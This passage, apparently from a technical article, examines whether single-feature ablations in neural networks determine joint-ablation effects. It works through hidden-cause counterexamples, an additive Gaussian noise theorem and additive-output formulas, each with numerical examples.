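| Run | X1, X2 | Y, first model | Y, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | U, U | U | U |
| do(X1=0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(X1=1) | 1, U | U | U |
| do(X2=0) | U, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(X2=1) | U, 1 | U | U |
| do(X1=0, X2=0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
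| do(X1=1, X2=0) | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(X1=1, X2=1) | 1, 1 | U | U |
| do(X1=0, X2=1) | 0, 1 | 0 | U |

The two models match in the first five rows, which contain everything that untouched and single-intervention runs can show. They differ only in the last row, where the average output is 0 in the first model and p in the second.

The two output equations give different results only when X1 is 0 and both X2 and U are 1. No single intervention produces this case. Forcing X1 to 0 also sets X2 to 0, and forcing X2 to 1 leaves X1 at 0 only when U is 0. The hidden cause is essential because if an independent coin replaced U in the output equation, do(X2=1) would sometimes produce X1 = 0 with the coin at 1, and the output would then distinguish the two models.

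This pair of models doesn't show that single ablations leave the effect of a joint ablation undetermined, because the models agree when both features are off. They differ when one feature is off and the other is on, as in an experiment that ablates one feature while steering another.

### A third copy

A different pair does show that a hidden shared cause can leave the joint effect undetermined. The hidden cause U is 1 if the prompt mentions France and 0 otherwise. Two features both detect this, so X1 = X2 = U. Neither feature influences the other, so they could come from one SAE at one layer. The output Y is 1 if the model mentions Paris and 0 otherwise.

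model A: Y = X1 OR X2
model B: Y = X1 OR X2 OR U

In model B, the information also reaches the output by a route that the analysis leaves out, so U is in effect a third copy of the information.

| Run | X1, X2 | Y, model A | Y, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | U, U | U | U |
| do(X1=0) | 0, U | U | U |
| do(X1=1) | 1, U | 1 | 1 |
| do(X2=0) | U, 0 | U | U |
| do(X2=1) | U, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(X1=0, X2=0) | 0, 0 | 0 | U |

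If either feature is forced to 1, both models output 1 regardless of the other feature, so these settings don't distinguish the models. With both features off, model A never mentions Paris, while model B mentions it as often as before the ablation. The average joint effect is therefore −p in A and 0 in B. Each single ablation has no effect in either model, so the sum rule predicts a joint effect of 0, which is correct for B but wrong for A.

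The joint effect can also be anything from −p to 0. If the third copy works on only a fraction q of the prompts that mention France, the joint effect is −p(1 − q), while all the single-intervention results stay the same. For an output that is always 0 or 1, this is the widest range the data could leave open, because both features are already off on prompts that don't mention France, so ablating them there changes nothing.

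Components that push towards the same output usually add to one another, so each has at least a small effect of its own. Exact copies with no individual effect are an extreme case. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that nobody had yet found a clear case in a large language model where several causes, each sufficient on its own, were active at once. Backup heads are a different case because they stay dormant until another head fails.

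*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found something close to it in a specially built model with 125 million parameters, some of whose units each compute an approximate AND of two inputs. Zeroing any one of these units typically changed the loss by almost nothing, while zeroing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. The units could be copies of one another, or a single computation could be spread thinly over many of them. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters removed one layer's block of units and added back simplified versions of its output, built from a limited number of directions. In the first layer, four directions restored 95% of the block's effect, which points to a handful of computations with about 180 units each. In two late layers it took about 256 directions, so the computation there was spread out. Ordinary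 transformers may contain fewer or more copies, and single ablations would be a poor way to find out.

### Which further information helps

More prompts of the same kind cannot separate models A and B, because they only reduce sampling error in the first five rows of the table, where the models' predictions already match. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues prove a general version of this for data collected without interventions in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). They divide the input combinations missing from a dataset into those that have not come up yet and those that never will. A larger dataset fills in only the first kind. If two candidate models differ on the second kind, any method's worst-case error is at least half the rate at which the models' predictions about interventions differ, no matter how much data the method gets.

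They also demonstrate the problem in image classifiers. They trained convolutional networks on 60,000 images of digits in which ink colour tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind, but when the experimenters edited single digits, the networks' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes 26% of the time.

Although the theorem covers only untouched runs, the same reasoning applies to single interventions. They produce some new combinations, but never the one that separates A from B, in which both features are off and U is on. Repeating the single ablations or setting one feature to other values doesn't help.

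Different prompts can help if they break the link between the features. Mueller gives the example of one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms. The two may look like copies on a narrow set of questions about countries, but a more varied set would include prompts that activate only one of them.

Recording U does not by itself solve the problem in either pair of models, because the decisive combination never occurs and so there is no output to record for it. Recording U helps when the features track it imperfectly. Suppose that in model B, half the prompts mention France, and each feature independently fails to activate on one in ten of those prompts. A researcher ablates feature 1 and looks at the runs in which feature 2 also happens to be off. U is on in only one in eleven of these runs, so the output is 1 only 9% of the time, whereas under joint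 ablation it would be 1 half the time. If U is recorded, the researcher can average the output separately for U = 0 and U = 1, which gives 0 and 1. Weighting these averages equally, because half of all prompts mention France, gives the correct answer of 0.5.

Recording the entire prompt would capture every hidden cause in a language model, but each prompt produces only one natural combination of feature values. Among runs that share a prompt, the second feature is therefore always on or always off unless a researcher intervenes on it. A useful record of the hidden cause U has to be coarse enough that the features still vary among runs with the same recorded value.

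If the researcher can find the third copy in the network, intervening on it is more informative than recording it. Ablating it alone has no effect, because the other two copies keep the output at 1. Mueller recommends also activating components on prompts where they are normally inactive. On a prompt that doesn't mention France, turning on the third copy in model B gives the missing combination, an output of 1 while both analysed features are off.

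The most direct solution is to turn both features off in the same forward pass. Doing this on one prompt that mentions France separates A from B, and repeating it on a sample of prompts gives the average effect. When there are many candidate models, Khanzadeh and colleagues repeatedly choose an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree and discard those that predict the result incorrectly. Once no allowed intervention separates the remaining candidates, they all correctly predict the network's response to every allowed intervention, provided that the true model was among the original candidates. An unnoticed extra route can violate this condition. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, some of these guarantees were void without any warning. Testing twenty more interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the void guarantees.

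Without any of this information, the researcher has to assume something about the equations, and different assumptions can give different answers. Suppose the output is a fixed function of X1 and X2 plus noise that may depend on U. The combination X1 = 0, X2 = 1 occurs under do(X1=0) when U is on and under do(X2=1) when U is off. The output is 1 in both cases, so the noise must be the same whether U is on or off. Since the output is 0 when both features are naturally off, it must also be 0 when both are ablated, as in model A. Suppose instead that the output is a sum of one term per feature, each of which may depend on U. Ablating either feature alone doesn't change the output, so ablating both doesn't change it, as in model B.

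## What can be recovered if the noise is additive and Gaussian?

If a hidden cause affects the output only by adding to it, we can determine the joint effect from runs with no intervention and runs that intervene on one feature, even when the features interact. Saengkyongam and Silva proved this for Gaussian noise.

### The model and the theorem

Their model lists the features in causal order, so that each one depends only on those before it:

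Xk = fk(X1, …, Xk−1) + Uk, for k = 1, …, K
Y = fY(X1, …, XK) + UY

The functions can have any shape. The noise terms have mean zero and are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. They can be correlated, and these correlations represent the hidden causes. If the topic of a prompt raises feature 1 and also raises the output through a path the analysis leaves out, the noise terms U1 and UY are positively correlated. The researcher has to know the causal order, which must contain no loops. In a forward pass, the order follows from where the features are in the network.

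According to the theorem, runs with no intervention and the K families of single-intervention runs together identify E[Y | do(x1, …, xK)] for any K ≥ 2. This expectation equals fY(x1, …, xK) because the noise has mean zero.

The theorem restricts the hidden cause, which can shift the output up or down but can't change how strongly a feature affects the output. It does not restrict fY, which can contain all the ANDs, ORs and higher-order interactions that break the sum rule. In the Boolean models that Saengkyongam and Silva used to show non-identifiability, the hidden cause enters through an AND, which the additive-noise model rules out. The condition for the sum rule was roughly the reverse, since it let each feature interact with the hidden cause but not with the other features.

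### The proof for two features

In untouched runs, the average output at given feature values is biased:

average output when X1 is x1 and X2 is x2 = fY(x1, x2) + average of UY in the same runs

The last term appears because the feature values carry information about the hidden causes. In the proof, comparing runs in which different features are set gives the size of this bias.

The researcher first finds f2 by setting X1 to a value x1 and averaging X2, which gives f2(x1). Averaging X2 over untouched runs where X1 equals x1 could give a different answer, because a hidden cause may affect both features. Once f2 is known, the researcher can compute the features' noise in each untouched run as U1 = X1 and U2 = X2 − f2(X1). These values give the variances of U1 and U2 and their covariance.

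The noise in the output is harder to get at, because fY is still unknown. Suppose the researcher sets X2 to x2 and selects the runs in which X1 happens to equal x1. Then

E[Y | X1=x1, do(X2=x2)] = fY(x1, x2) + E[UY | X1=x1]

Only X1 appears in the noise term, because a value that the researcher chose for X2 reveals nothing about the hidden causes. When the researcher sets X1 instead and lets X2 respond, the noise term disappears altogether:

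E[Y | do(X1=x1)] = average of fY(x1, f2(x1) + U2) over U2

These two quantities are not yet comparable, since one has X2 fixed at x2 and the other has X2 varying. So the researcher averages the first one over the values f2(x1) + U2, which are the values X2 takes when X1 is set to x1. Both quantities then contain the same average of fY, and the difference between them is E[UY | X1=x1]. Subtracting this correction gives the target:

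fY(x1, x2) = E[Y | X1=x1, do(X2=x2)] − E[UY | X1=x1]

Saengkyongam and Silva take a slightly longer route to finish. They convert the correction into a covariance between U1 and UY, then make the same comparison with the roles of X1 and X2 swapped to get the covariance between U2 and UY. They use both covariances to correct the untouched average. With Gaussian noise, the bias in that average is b1·u1 + b2·u2, where u1 and u2 are the noise values that produce x1 and x2, and the weights b1 and b2 follow from the covariances.

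### A worked example

Let the equations be

X1 = U1
X2 = 0.5·X1 + U2
Y = X1 + 2·X2 + X1·X2 + UY

All three noise terms have variance 1. U1 and UY have covariance 0.6 because of a hidden cause, and the other covariances are zero.

If the researcher sets X1 to 2 and X2 to 1, the average output is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the researcher sets only X2 to 1, the runs where X1 is observed at 2 average 7.2, because a high X1 is evidence that the hidden cause is high, which raises the expected value of UY to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

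The researcher can recover the correction from the data without knowing the 0.6. In runs where X1 is observed at 2 and X2 is set to x2, the output averages 3.2 + 4·x2. When the researcher sets X1 to 2 and leaves X2 alone, X2 averages 1, so this formula gives an average output of 7.2. The actual average in those runs is 6, so the formula is 1.2 too high. The same correction works for every value of X2. With X2 set to 3, for example, the formula gives 15.2, and subtracting 1.2 gives the true joint value of 14.

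At the point (2, 1), the runs with only X1 set happen to average 6, the correct joint value, without any correction, because X2 averages 1 in those runs and the output is linear in X2. At (2, 3), they still average 6, but the correct value is 14.

The sum rule fails here. Relative to the average output of 0.5 without intervention, setting X1 to 2 has a single effect of +5.5, and setting X2 to 1 has a single effect of +1.5. These add up to +7.0, but the joint effect is +5.5.

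The table shows how the correction changes with X1 when X2 is set to 1.

| X1 | Output with both set | Output with X1 only observed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.2 | 1.2 |

The correction is 0.6 times the distance of X1 from its mean, so it is zero when X1 is at its mean. An average value of X1 gives no reason to expect UY to be above or below its own average. A researcher estimating the effect of mean-ablating feature 1 while setting feature 2 could therefore use the selected runs without correction. Zero ablation still requires the correction unless the feature's mean is zero.

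### More than two features

The proof extends to K features by induction. The researcher learns the features' equations in causal order, treating X3 as the output for features 1 and 2, then X4 as the output for features 1 to 3, and so on. Once every fk is known, the researcher can compute every feature's noise from the untouched runs, and only the relation between those noises and UY remains unknown.

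Saengkyongam and Silva find it by dropping the last feature from the model and applying the result for one feature fewer. This step of their written proof has a gap, because they average over the dropped feature's noise as if it were independent of the earlier features' noise, although the theorem allows them to be correlated.

A direct comparison closes the gap. At the same feature values x, with corresponding noises u1, …, uK, the average outputs are:

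- untouched runs: fY(x) + b1·u1 + … + bK·uK
- runs with Xk set and the rest observed: fY(x) + a weighted sum of all the noises except uk

Subtracting the average over runs with Xk set from the untouched average removes fY. The weight on uk in the difference is bk, because the average with Xk set has no uk term. Each family of single interventions supplies one weight, and together the weights give the whole correction to the untouched average. In the worked example, untouched runs at (2, 1) average 7.2, and runs with X1 set to 2 and X2 observed at 1 average 6. The noises are u1 = 2 and u2 = 0, so the difference of 1.2 equals 2·b1, which gives b1 = 0.6.

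Although the theorem allows an "arbitrary" covariance matrix, the proof has to invert the part that describes the features. This is impossible if one feature's noise is an exact weighted sum of the others', and the theorem can then fail. Suppose three features are exact copies, all equal to the same U. In every untouched or single-intervention run, at least two of them have the same value, so the product

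(X1 − X2)·(X2 − X3)·(X3 − X1)

is always zero. These runs can't reveal whether the output contains this product, but setting the three features to 0, 1 and 2 would, because the product is then 2. Features that are nearly copies satisfy the theorem, but the estimated weights become very sensitive to sampling error.

### What the theorem needs as data

The proof requires much more data than one ablation score per feature. It averages over the values X2 takes naturally, so the researcher has to set X2 to many values across that range. It also selects runs by the value of X1 while X2 is set, so the researcher has to record the other features in every run.

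Testing many levels is not enough without those records. Suppose we add the term (X1² − 1)·(X2 − 0.5·X1) to the output in the worked example. The term averages zero in untouched runs, in runs with X1 set to any value, and in runs with X2 set to any value, so a researcher who measured only the average output at every level of each feature could not tell the altered model from the original. But if X1 is set to 0 and X2 to 1, the average output is 2 in the original model and 1 in the altered one. A researcher who recorded X1 could detect this difference from single-feature interventions, because runs with X2 set to 1 and X1 observed at 0 also average 2 in the original model and 1 in the altered one.

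Someone with access only to published single-feature effects therefore cannot apply the theorem. A researcher with access to the network can collect the necessary data using a manageable number of settings. For example, sixteen features at five strengths each require 80 single-feature settings. Each setting needs enough prompts to show how the output varies with the other fifteen features.

### Estimating the model from finite data

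With more than a few features, almost no two runs have matching values, so the comparisons in the proof are impractical. Saengkyongam and Silva instead fit all the equations at once by maximum likelihood, choosing the functions and noise covariances that make the observed data most probable.

For each run, Saengkyongam and Silva subtract the fitted functions from the observed values to get the noises, then compute how probable those noises are under a Gaussian distribution. They leave out the equation for any feature the researcher set in that run, because that equation was not operating. All the runs share the same functions, so information passes between the families. The fitting alternates between two steps. The first improves the functions by a standard method such as gradient descent while the covariances stay fixed. The second computes the covariances directly from the leftover noise,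 without changing the functions. They warn that a very large set of untouched runs could dominate the fit, and they leave this problem open.

They compared this estimator with a regression that pools all the runs and predicts the output from the features. Pooling mixes biased and unbiased averages. At (2, 1) in the worked example, a flexible pooled regression would converge to a value between 6 and 7.2, depending on the share of runs from each family. More data in the same proportions would not remove this bias.

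Saengkyongam and Silva ran a synthetic test with three features, each influencing the later ones. The output's noise had correlations of −0.5 to −0.6 with the features' noises. They tried linear functions and functions with pairwise products, with between 100 and 25,600 runs per family, and measured the error on 100,000 random joint settings. Their estimator's error shrank towards zero as the number of runs grew, while the pooled regression stayed biased. They also generated models at random, and with 6,400 runs their estimator was more accurate than the pooled regression in about 99% of them. Giving the regression an extra input that identified which feature had been set in each run made its predictions worse.

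For a more realistic test, they used a ten-gene network from DREAM4, a benchmark for reconstructing gene-regulation networks. They removed loops, fitted an additive-noise model to the expression data and generated new data from the fitted model, with nine genes as features and the tenth as the output. With 6,400 runs per family, their estimator predicted the joint effects almost as well as the true equations did. It also ranked the joint settings more accurately than the pooled regression did, which matters for finding the best combination.

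They then varied the strength of the hidden causes by capping the correlation between any two noise terms at 0.1, 0.35, 0.65 or 0.8. With a cap of 0.1, the two methods performed about equally well. The regression deteriorated sharply as the cap rose, but their estimator did not.

These results show that the estimator works when its assumptions hold, but not that genes satisfy those assumptions, because even the gene data came from a model with additive Gaussian noise. Both methods also used the correct form of the equations, with no interactions beyond pairs, so a researcher who has to guess the form of fY faces a harder problem.

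Saengkyongam and Silva refitted the model on 50 resampled datasets and compared its predictions for ten joint settings. Even though the model had the right equations, its predictions varied most for the settings least likely to occur naturally. Predictions for joint ablation can be uncertain for the same reason. If two features nearly always fire together at high values, single ablations produce runs with one of them at zero, but few or none with both near zero. The prediction for ablating both then depends on the assumed shape of fY.

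### From joint effects back to single ones

In *Disentangling Causal Effects from Sets of Interventions*, Jeunen, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) studied the reverse problem of whether untouched runs and joint interventions determine the single effects. They found that assuming additive Gaussian noise is not enough to determine them if one feature influences another, even though joint runs reveal fY directly.

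Their counterexample has two models in which X1 = U1 and Y = X1·X2 + UY. They differ in how X2 arises:

first model: X2 = X1 + U2, where U2 always equals U1
second model: X2 = 2·X1, with no noise

In untouched runs, X2 is twice X1 in both models. In joint runs, the researcher sets both features, which overrides the equation for X2, so the researcher cannot learn from these runs how much of X2 comes from X1. The models give different results when the researcher sets only X1. With X1 set to 3, X2 averages 3 in the first model and 6 in the second, and the average output is 9 or 18. In such a pair, the effect of setting only the later feature, X2, is still identifiable, because X2 does not affect X1.

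If no feature influences another, as with features from one SAE at one layer, joint runs on all the features and untouched runs are enough to determine the effect of ablating each feature alone. The joint runs give fY, the untouched runs give the noise covariances, and the researcher adds the expected noise back in for the features left at their natural values. Jeunen and colleagues also allow the researcher to record other variables that influence the features and the output, such as a patient's age, if these are independent of the hidden causes. Effects can then differ between groups.

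The fitted model can predict the effects of untested combinations. Jeunen and colleagues simulated four features and trained on runs without interventions and runs with interventions on three overlapping pairs of features (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4). They predicted the output for all 16 sets of intervened features, 12 of which were absent from the training data. With enough data, the error approached the minimum set by the noise in the output.

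A second test combined the distribution of age, gender and consciousness from a stroke trial with an invented equation for how aspirin and heparin affect recovery. Using 512 samples with no intervention and 512 with a joint intervention on both drugs, the method predicted the effect of aspirin alone with close to the best possible accuracy. The gap widened slightly as confounding grew. The simulated noise was additive and Gaussian, as in the gene experiment, so the result shows how well the method estimates effects when that assumption holds and is little evidence about real patients.

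### Noise that is not Gaussian

The subtraction for two features doesn't require Gaussian noise, only that the output's noise is additive and that the runs cover the relevant combinations of values. Suppose the output noise in the worked example is UY = 0.6·(U1² − 1). This noise has zero mean and zero covariance with U1, so a correction computed from covariances would be zero everywhere. The true correction is −0.6 when X1 is 0 and 1.8 when X1 is 2, and the subtraction recovers both values. The correction is no longer zero at the mean of X1, because it was zero there before only due to the Gaussian noise.

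The argument for more features also works without Gaussian noise. Suppose two candidate functions for the output both fit all the single-intervention runs. In runs with Xk set, the correction must account for any difference between the candidates, and that correction can depend on every feature's noise except Uk. The difference therefore can't depend on Uk either. This is true for every k, so the difference is a constant, which must be zero because the noise averages zero. The argument requires the single-intervention runs to cover all combinations of feature values, which they don't when three features are exact copies.

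Gaussian noise mainly makes estimation easier, because the correction then has one weight per feature. In general, the correction is an unknown function of many noises, which the researcher would have to learn from data. Jeunen and colleagues make a similar point about their method, which only requires an estimate of the expected output noise given the observed features, from any model that predicts it well.

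Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2025) extend the reverse result to features that influence one another in *Identification of Average Outcome under Interventions in Confounded Additive Noise Models*. They recover the effect of intervening on any subset of features from runs with no features set, runs with all features set, and, for each feature, runs with its direct causes set. Their proof assumes Gaussian noise, but they expect it to hold for distributions whose conditional averages depend only on means and variances.

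They tested their method on a simulated healthcare network that violates the Gaussian assumption because two of its hidden causes take discrete values. The errors were larger than in their Gaussian simulations, but they judged the estimates reasonably precise. Their training data included runs with all four features set, so the test did not show whether the method can predict joint effects from single ones.

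Elahi and colleagues also state that their set of experiments is necessary, which conflicts with Saengkyongam and Silva's theorem. With two features, the single interventions give the single effects, and the joint effect follows from the theorem without a joint run. The proof of necessity relies on two equations that differ at a single value of a feature's causes. Such a difference has no practical importance and cannot occur if the equations are continuous.

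Other methods replace the noise assumption. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (Garrido Mejia and Kirschbaum, 2024) uses the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution with the most uncertainty among those that match the available data. This gives a single answer even when the data are consistent with several. Models A and B, the two accounts of how a network comes to mention Paris, have identical single-intervention data, so the method would make the same prediction for both and be wrong for at least one. *Causal Aggregation* (Roquero Gimenez and Rothenhäusler, 2022) combines experiments that each manipulate only a few variables. It deals mainly with joint effects that are linear and so have no interactions.

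Kekić and colleagues allow discrete variables and noise of any distribution, but they require the output to be a sum of separate terms, one for each feature.

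## What can be recovered if the features contribute additively to the output?

Kekić and colleagues allow a hidden cause to change how strongly a feature affects the output, which the Gaussian theorem rules out. In exchange, each feature must have its own term in the output and its own hidden cause:

Y = f1(A1, C1) + f2(A2, C2) + … + fK(AK, CK) + U

The functions can have any shape, the variables may be discrete, the noise may have any distribution, and the features may influence one another in any pattern without loops. Each Ck must affect only feature k and the output, the hidden causes must be independent of one another, and U must be noise unrelated to the features. Runs with no intervention, a single intervention and joint interventions must also share the same support, so any combination of feature values that the researcher wants to set must occur when at most one feature is set.

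Under these conditions, untouched runs and single-intervention runs identify the joint effect. The proof gives an explicit formula.

### Three averages

The formula comes from comparing what each feature's term contributes in different kinds of runs. Write sk for the average of feature k's term when the researcher sets the feature to ak, and ok for its average when the feature is only observed at ak. The two can differ because an observed value carries information about Ck and a set value does not. The output then has the following averages at the feature values a = (a1, …, aK):

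- untouched runs: E[Y | a] = o1 + o2 + … + oK
- runs with only feature j set: E[Y | do(aj), other features observed at a] = sj + the ok of every other feature
- joint runs: E[Y | do(a)] = s1 + s2 + … + sK

The middle line relies on each hidden cause being private. Setting feature j removes the information about Cj but leaves the information about every other Ck unchanged. The information about Ck comes only from feature k and the features that directly influence it, and all of these keep the same values.

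Adding up the middle line over all K features gives each sk once and each ok K − 1 times. Subtracting the untouched average K − 1 times leaves the joint average:

E[Y | do(a)] = sum over j of E[Y | do(aj), other features observed at a] − (K − 1)·E[Y | a]

As a numerical check, let C1 and C2 be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, let A1 match C1 and A2 match C2 with probability 0.8 each, and let Y = 2·A1 + 3·C1 + A2 + 4·C2. When A1 is naturally 0, C1 is 1 only a fifth of the time, so 2·A1 + 3·C1 averages 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. When the researcher sets A1 to 0, C1 is still 1 half the time, so the same sum averages 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

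| Term | Observed at 0 | Set to 0 | Observed at 1 | Set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·A1 + 3·C1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| A2 + 4·C2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

When both features are 0, the output averages 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 if only A1 was set to 0, 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 if only A2 was, and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 in untouched runs. The formula gives 2.3 + 2.6 − 1.4 = 3.5, which matches the true average when both are set to 0, 1.5 + 2.0.

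### What the formula adds to the sum rule

The sum rule works just as well in this example. The average output is 5.0, and zero-ablating A1 lowers it by 1.0 and A2 by 0.5, so the rule again gives 3.5 for ablating both. The rule is exact here because neither feature influences the other, and it doesn't require the researcher to record the other features.

The formula becomes useful when one feature influences another. Consider again the example in which A1 is a fair coin, A2 copies A1 except on the fifth of prompts where a hidden cause C is 1, and Y = A1 + 2·A2 + 5·C. The true joint effect of zero-ablating both features is −1.5, but the sum rule gives −2.1, and selecting the runs with A1 ablated and A2 naturally at 0 gives −2.5. This example satisfies the conditions of the theorem, since C affects only A2 and the output. The three averages at (0, 0) are:

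- A1 set, A2 observed: 0
- A2 set, A1 observed: 1.0
- both observed: 0

The formula gives 0 + 1.0 − 0 = 1.0, and subtracting the untouched average of 2.5 gives the correct effect, −1.5. The selected runs were missing C's contribution. The runs with A2 set include it, because C is 1 on a fifth of them whatever the value of A1.

Predicting the effect of one joint setting requires intervening on each feature at only one value. For example, predicting the effect of zero-ablating sixteen features takes sixteen single-feature ablations and the untouched runs, whereas the method for Gaussian noise requires setting each feature to many values. Both methods require recording the values of the other features in every run.

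Such records are needed even in a special case where Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and colleagues state that they are unnecessary. In this case, two features and an output are each 0 or 1, and hidden causes may link the features to each other but not to the output. The authors argue that the distribution of the features and the average output under each single intervention determine the joint effect, because there are four equations for four unknowns, but these equations are not independent. For example, let the features be independent fair coins. In one model the output is another fair coin, and in a second model it is 1 exactly when the two features are equal. Setting either feature to either value gives an average output of 0.5 in both models, but setting both to 0 gives 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. A record of both features in the same runs would distinguish the models.

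### When two features share a hidden cause

The formula fails if the features share a hidden cause. Suppose a fair coin C takes the value 0 or 1, each feature matches C with probability 0.8 independently of the other, and the output is Y = 3·C. Neither feature affects the output, so the average output stays at 1.5 when both are set to 0.

If the researcher sets A1 to 0 and selects runs where A2 is 0, the value of A2 is still evidence that C is 0, so the output averages only 0.6. It also averages 0.6 when the features' roles are swapped, and about 0.18 in untouched runs where both features are 0. The formula gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.18 = 1.02 instead of 1.5, and more data would not correct this error. The sum rule is exact here, since both single effects and the joint effect are zero, so a researcher who switches to the formula as a safer option can introduce an error.

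A hidden cause shared by two features can make the formula wrong even if it doesn't affect the output. Let V be a fair coin, let A1 = V, and let A2 copy V except when C2 is 1, which happens on a fifth of prompts. If Y = 5·C2, the correct joint average is 1.0. The average is also 1.0 when either feature is set to 0 and the other is observed at 0, but it is 0 in untouched runs where both features are 0, so the formula gives 2.0. Untouched runs can't reveal the error, because they have the same distribution as runs of a model in which A1 directly causes A2 and the formula is correct. To tell whether the formula applies, the researcher has to know why the features are correlated.

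Single-intervention runs can sometimes reveal a shared cause. If no feature influences another and the additive model is correct, the difference in output between setting feature j and observing it at the same value is sj − oj, which should not depend on the values of the other features. In the example with two coins, this difference is 0.9 for A1 at 0 whether A2 is 0 or 1. In the example with one coin, it is 0.42 when A2 is 0 and 0.9 when A2 is 1, which rules out the additive model with private causes. A constant difference does not prove the model correct, but the check uses only data that the formula already requires.

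### Grouping features into blocks

Kekić and colleagues extend the theorem to features that violate its conditions by grouping them into blocks. Features that interact in the output or share a hidden cause go into the same block, and the formula treats each block as a single feature. With M blocks it becomes

E[Y | do(a)] = sum over blocks of E[Y | do(the block's values), other features observed at a] − (M − 1)·E[Y | a]

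Each block then needs its own joint runs, in which the researcher sets all of the block's features together. Additivity between blocks makes joint runs across several blocks unnecessary, but the theorem gives no way to avoid joint runs within a block.

For example, take the two features that share the coin C and add a third feature, which matches its own coin C3 with probability 0.8. Let Y = 3·C + 4·C3. With all three features at 0, the averages are:

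- features 1 and 2 set, feature 3 observed: 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3
- feature 3 set, features 1 and 2 observed: 0.18 + 2.0 = 2.18
- all observed: 0.18 + 0.8 = 0.98

The formula gives 2.3 + 2.18 − 0.98 = 3.5, the true joint average. Six features at five levels each have 15,625 joint settings, but splitting the features into three blocks of two reduces this to 25 settings per block. This reduction disappears if one hidden cause affects all the features, because they then form a single block.

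The rule for forming blocks is stricter than it has to be. In the derivation, all the averages are taken at the same feature values, so it makes no difference if a term depends on several features. The formula also holds for

Y = f1(A1, …, AK, C1) + … + fK(A1, …, AK, CK) + U

provided that each hidden cause is still private to one feature. The features can interact in the output, and each hidden cause can alter those interactions, but hidden causes can't interact with one another.

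In the worked example for the Gaussian theorem, the output contains the product X1·X2, and X1 has a hidden cause. At (2, 1), the average output is 6 with X1 set, 7.2 with X2 set and 7.2 in untouched runs. The formula gives 6 + 7.2 − 7.2 = 6, which is correct even though the features interact. But with private coins and Y = 4·C1·C2, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.64 at (0, 0), while the true joint average is 1. Interacting features therefore need to share a block only if their hidden causes also interact.

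Allowing arbitrary interactions makes the output harder to estimate. If the output is additive across features and no feature influences another, five features with five levels each require 25 averages for observed values and 25 for set values. With arbitrary interactions, the researcher has to estimate the output separately for each of 3,125 combinations, many of which may rarely occur.

### Accuracy and the cost in data

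Kekić and colleagues propose a practical estimator that learns each feature's confounded and unconfounded contributions, which correspond to ok and sk. They compared it with three other estimators on 100 randomly generated models with five features each. It was about as accurate as an estimator trained directly on joint runs and more accurate than one that used only untouched runs. The synthetic data came from models that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment tests the estimation method, not whether real systems are additive.

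The formula needs a lot of data because it adds and subtracts several noisy averages. With five features, it adds five single-intervention averages and subtracts four times the average without any intervention. If every average comes from the same number of runs with the same spread, the result has 5 + 4² = 21 times the variance of one joint average from that many runs, and it takes six times as many runs in total.

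Dividing the runs more sensibly between the families helps, but matching the precision of a direct joint measurement still takes (2K − 1)² times as many usable runs, which is 9 times for two features, 81 for five and 361 for ten. If untouched runs don't count toward the total, the factor for five features falls to 25. These figures assume that a single combination is estimated by plain averaging. A fitted additive model can do better because it also uses runs at other combinations.

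Each of these runs is also harder to obtain than a joint run, because it is usable only if the other features happen to take the right values, whereas every run with a joint intervention is usable. The method is therefore a poor way to learn about one combination that the researcher could test directly. It makes more sense if joint runs are impossible or if one fitted model has to cover thousands of combinations.

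### Factors instead of terms

Another approach assumes that the interventions act on separate factors of a probability distribution instead of separate terms of an average. Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, describe each experiment by a list of switches, one per possible intervention. For ablation, a switch is 1 if the researcher ablates the feature and 0 otherwise. The distribution of the recorded quantities x then has the form

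p(x; switches) ∝ f1(x; switches in group 1) × f2(x; switches in group 2) × …

The symbol ∝ means that the product has to be rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The factors are unknown positive functions. Each can depend on everything the researcher recorded, but only on the switches in its own group. A switch can stand for any well-defined change to the system, including a random one. The researcher doesn't need a causal order, and the system can contain feedback loops.

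For a small example, suppose that there are three features, that features 1 and 2 share one factor and that features 2 and 3 share another. The researcher records only whether the model mentions Paris. With a yes-or-no outcome, it is convenient to work with the odds, the probability of mentioning Paris divided by the probability of not mentioning it. The researcher has tested six of the eight possible combinations of ablations, with these invented results:

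| Features ablated | Odds of mentioning Paris | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Measured |
| 1 | 4 | Measured |
| 2 | 4 | Measured |
| 3 | 2 | Measured |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | Measured |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | Measured |
| 1 and 3 | 4 × 2 / 8 = 1 | Inferred |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 × 2 / 4 = 0.5 | Inferred |

Feature 1 shares no factor with feature 3, so the proportional effect of ablating feature 1 can depend on feature 2 but not on feature 3. When feature 2 is already ablated, ablating feature 1 divides the odds by four, from 4 to 1. It must also divide them by four when features 2 and 3 are both already ablated, so the odds fall from 2 to 0.5, a probability of one third. The odds with only features 1 and 3 ablated can be calculated in the same way from the runs in which feature 2 is intact. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues use this pattern of factors and runs to introduce their general result.

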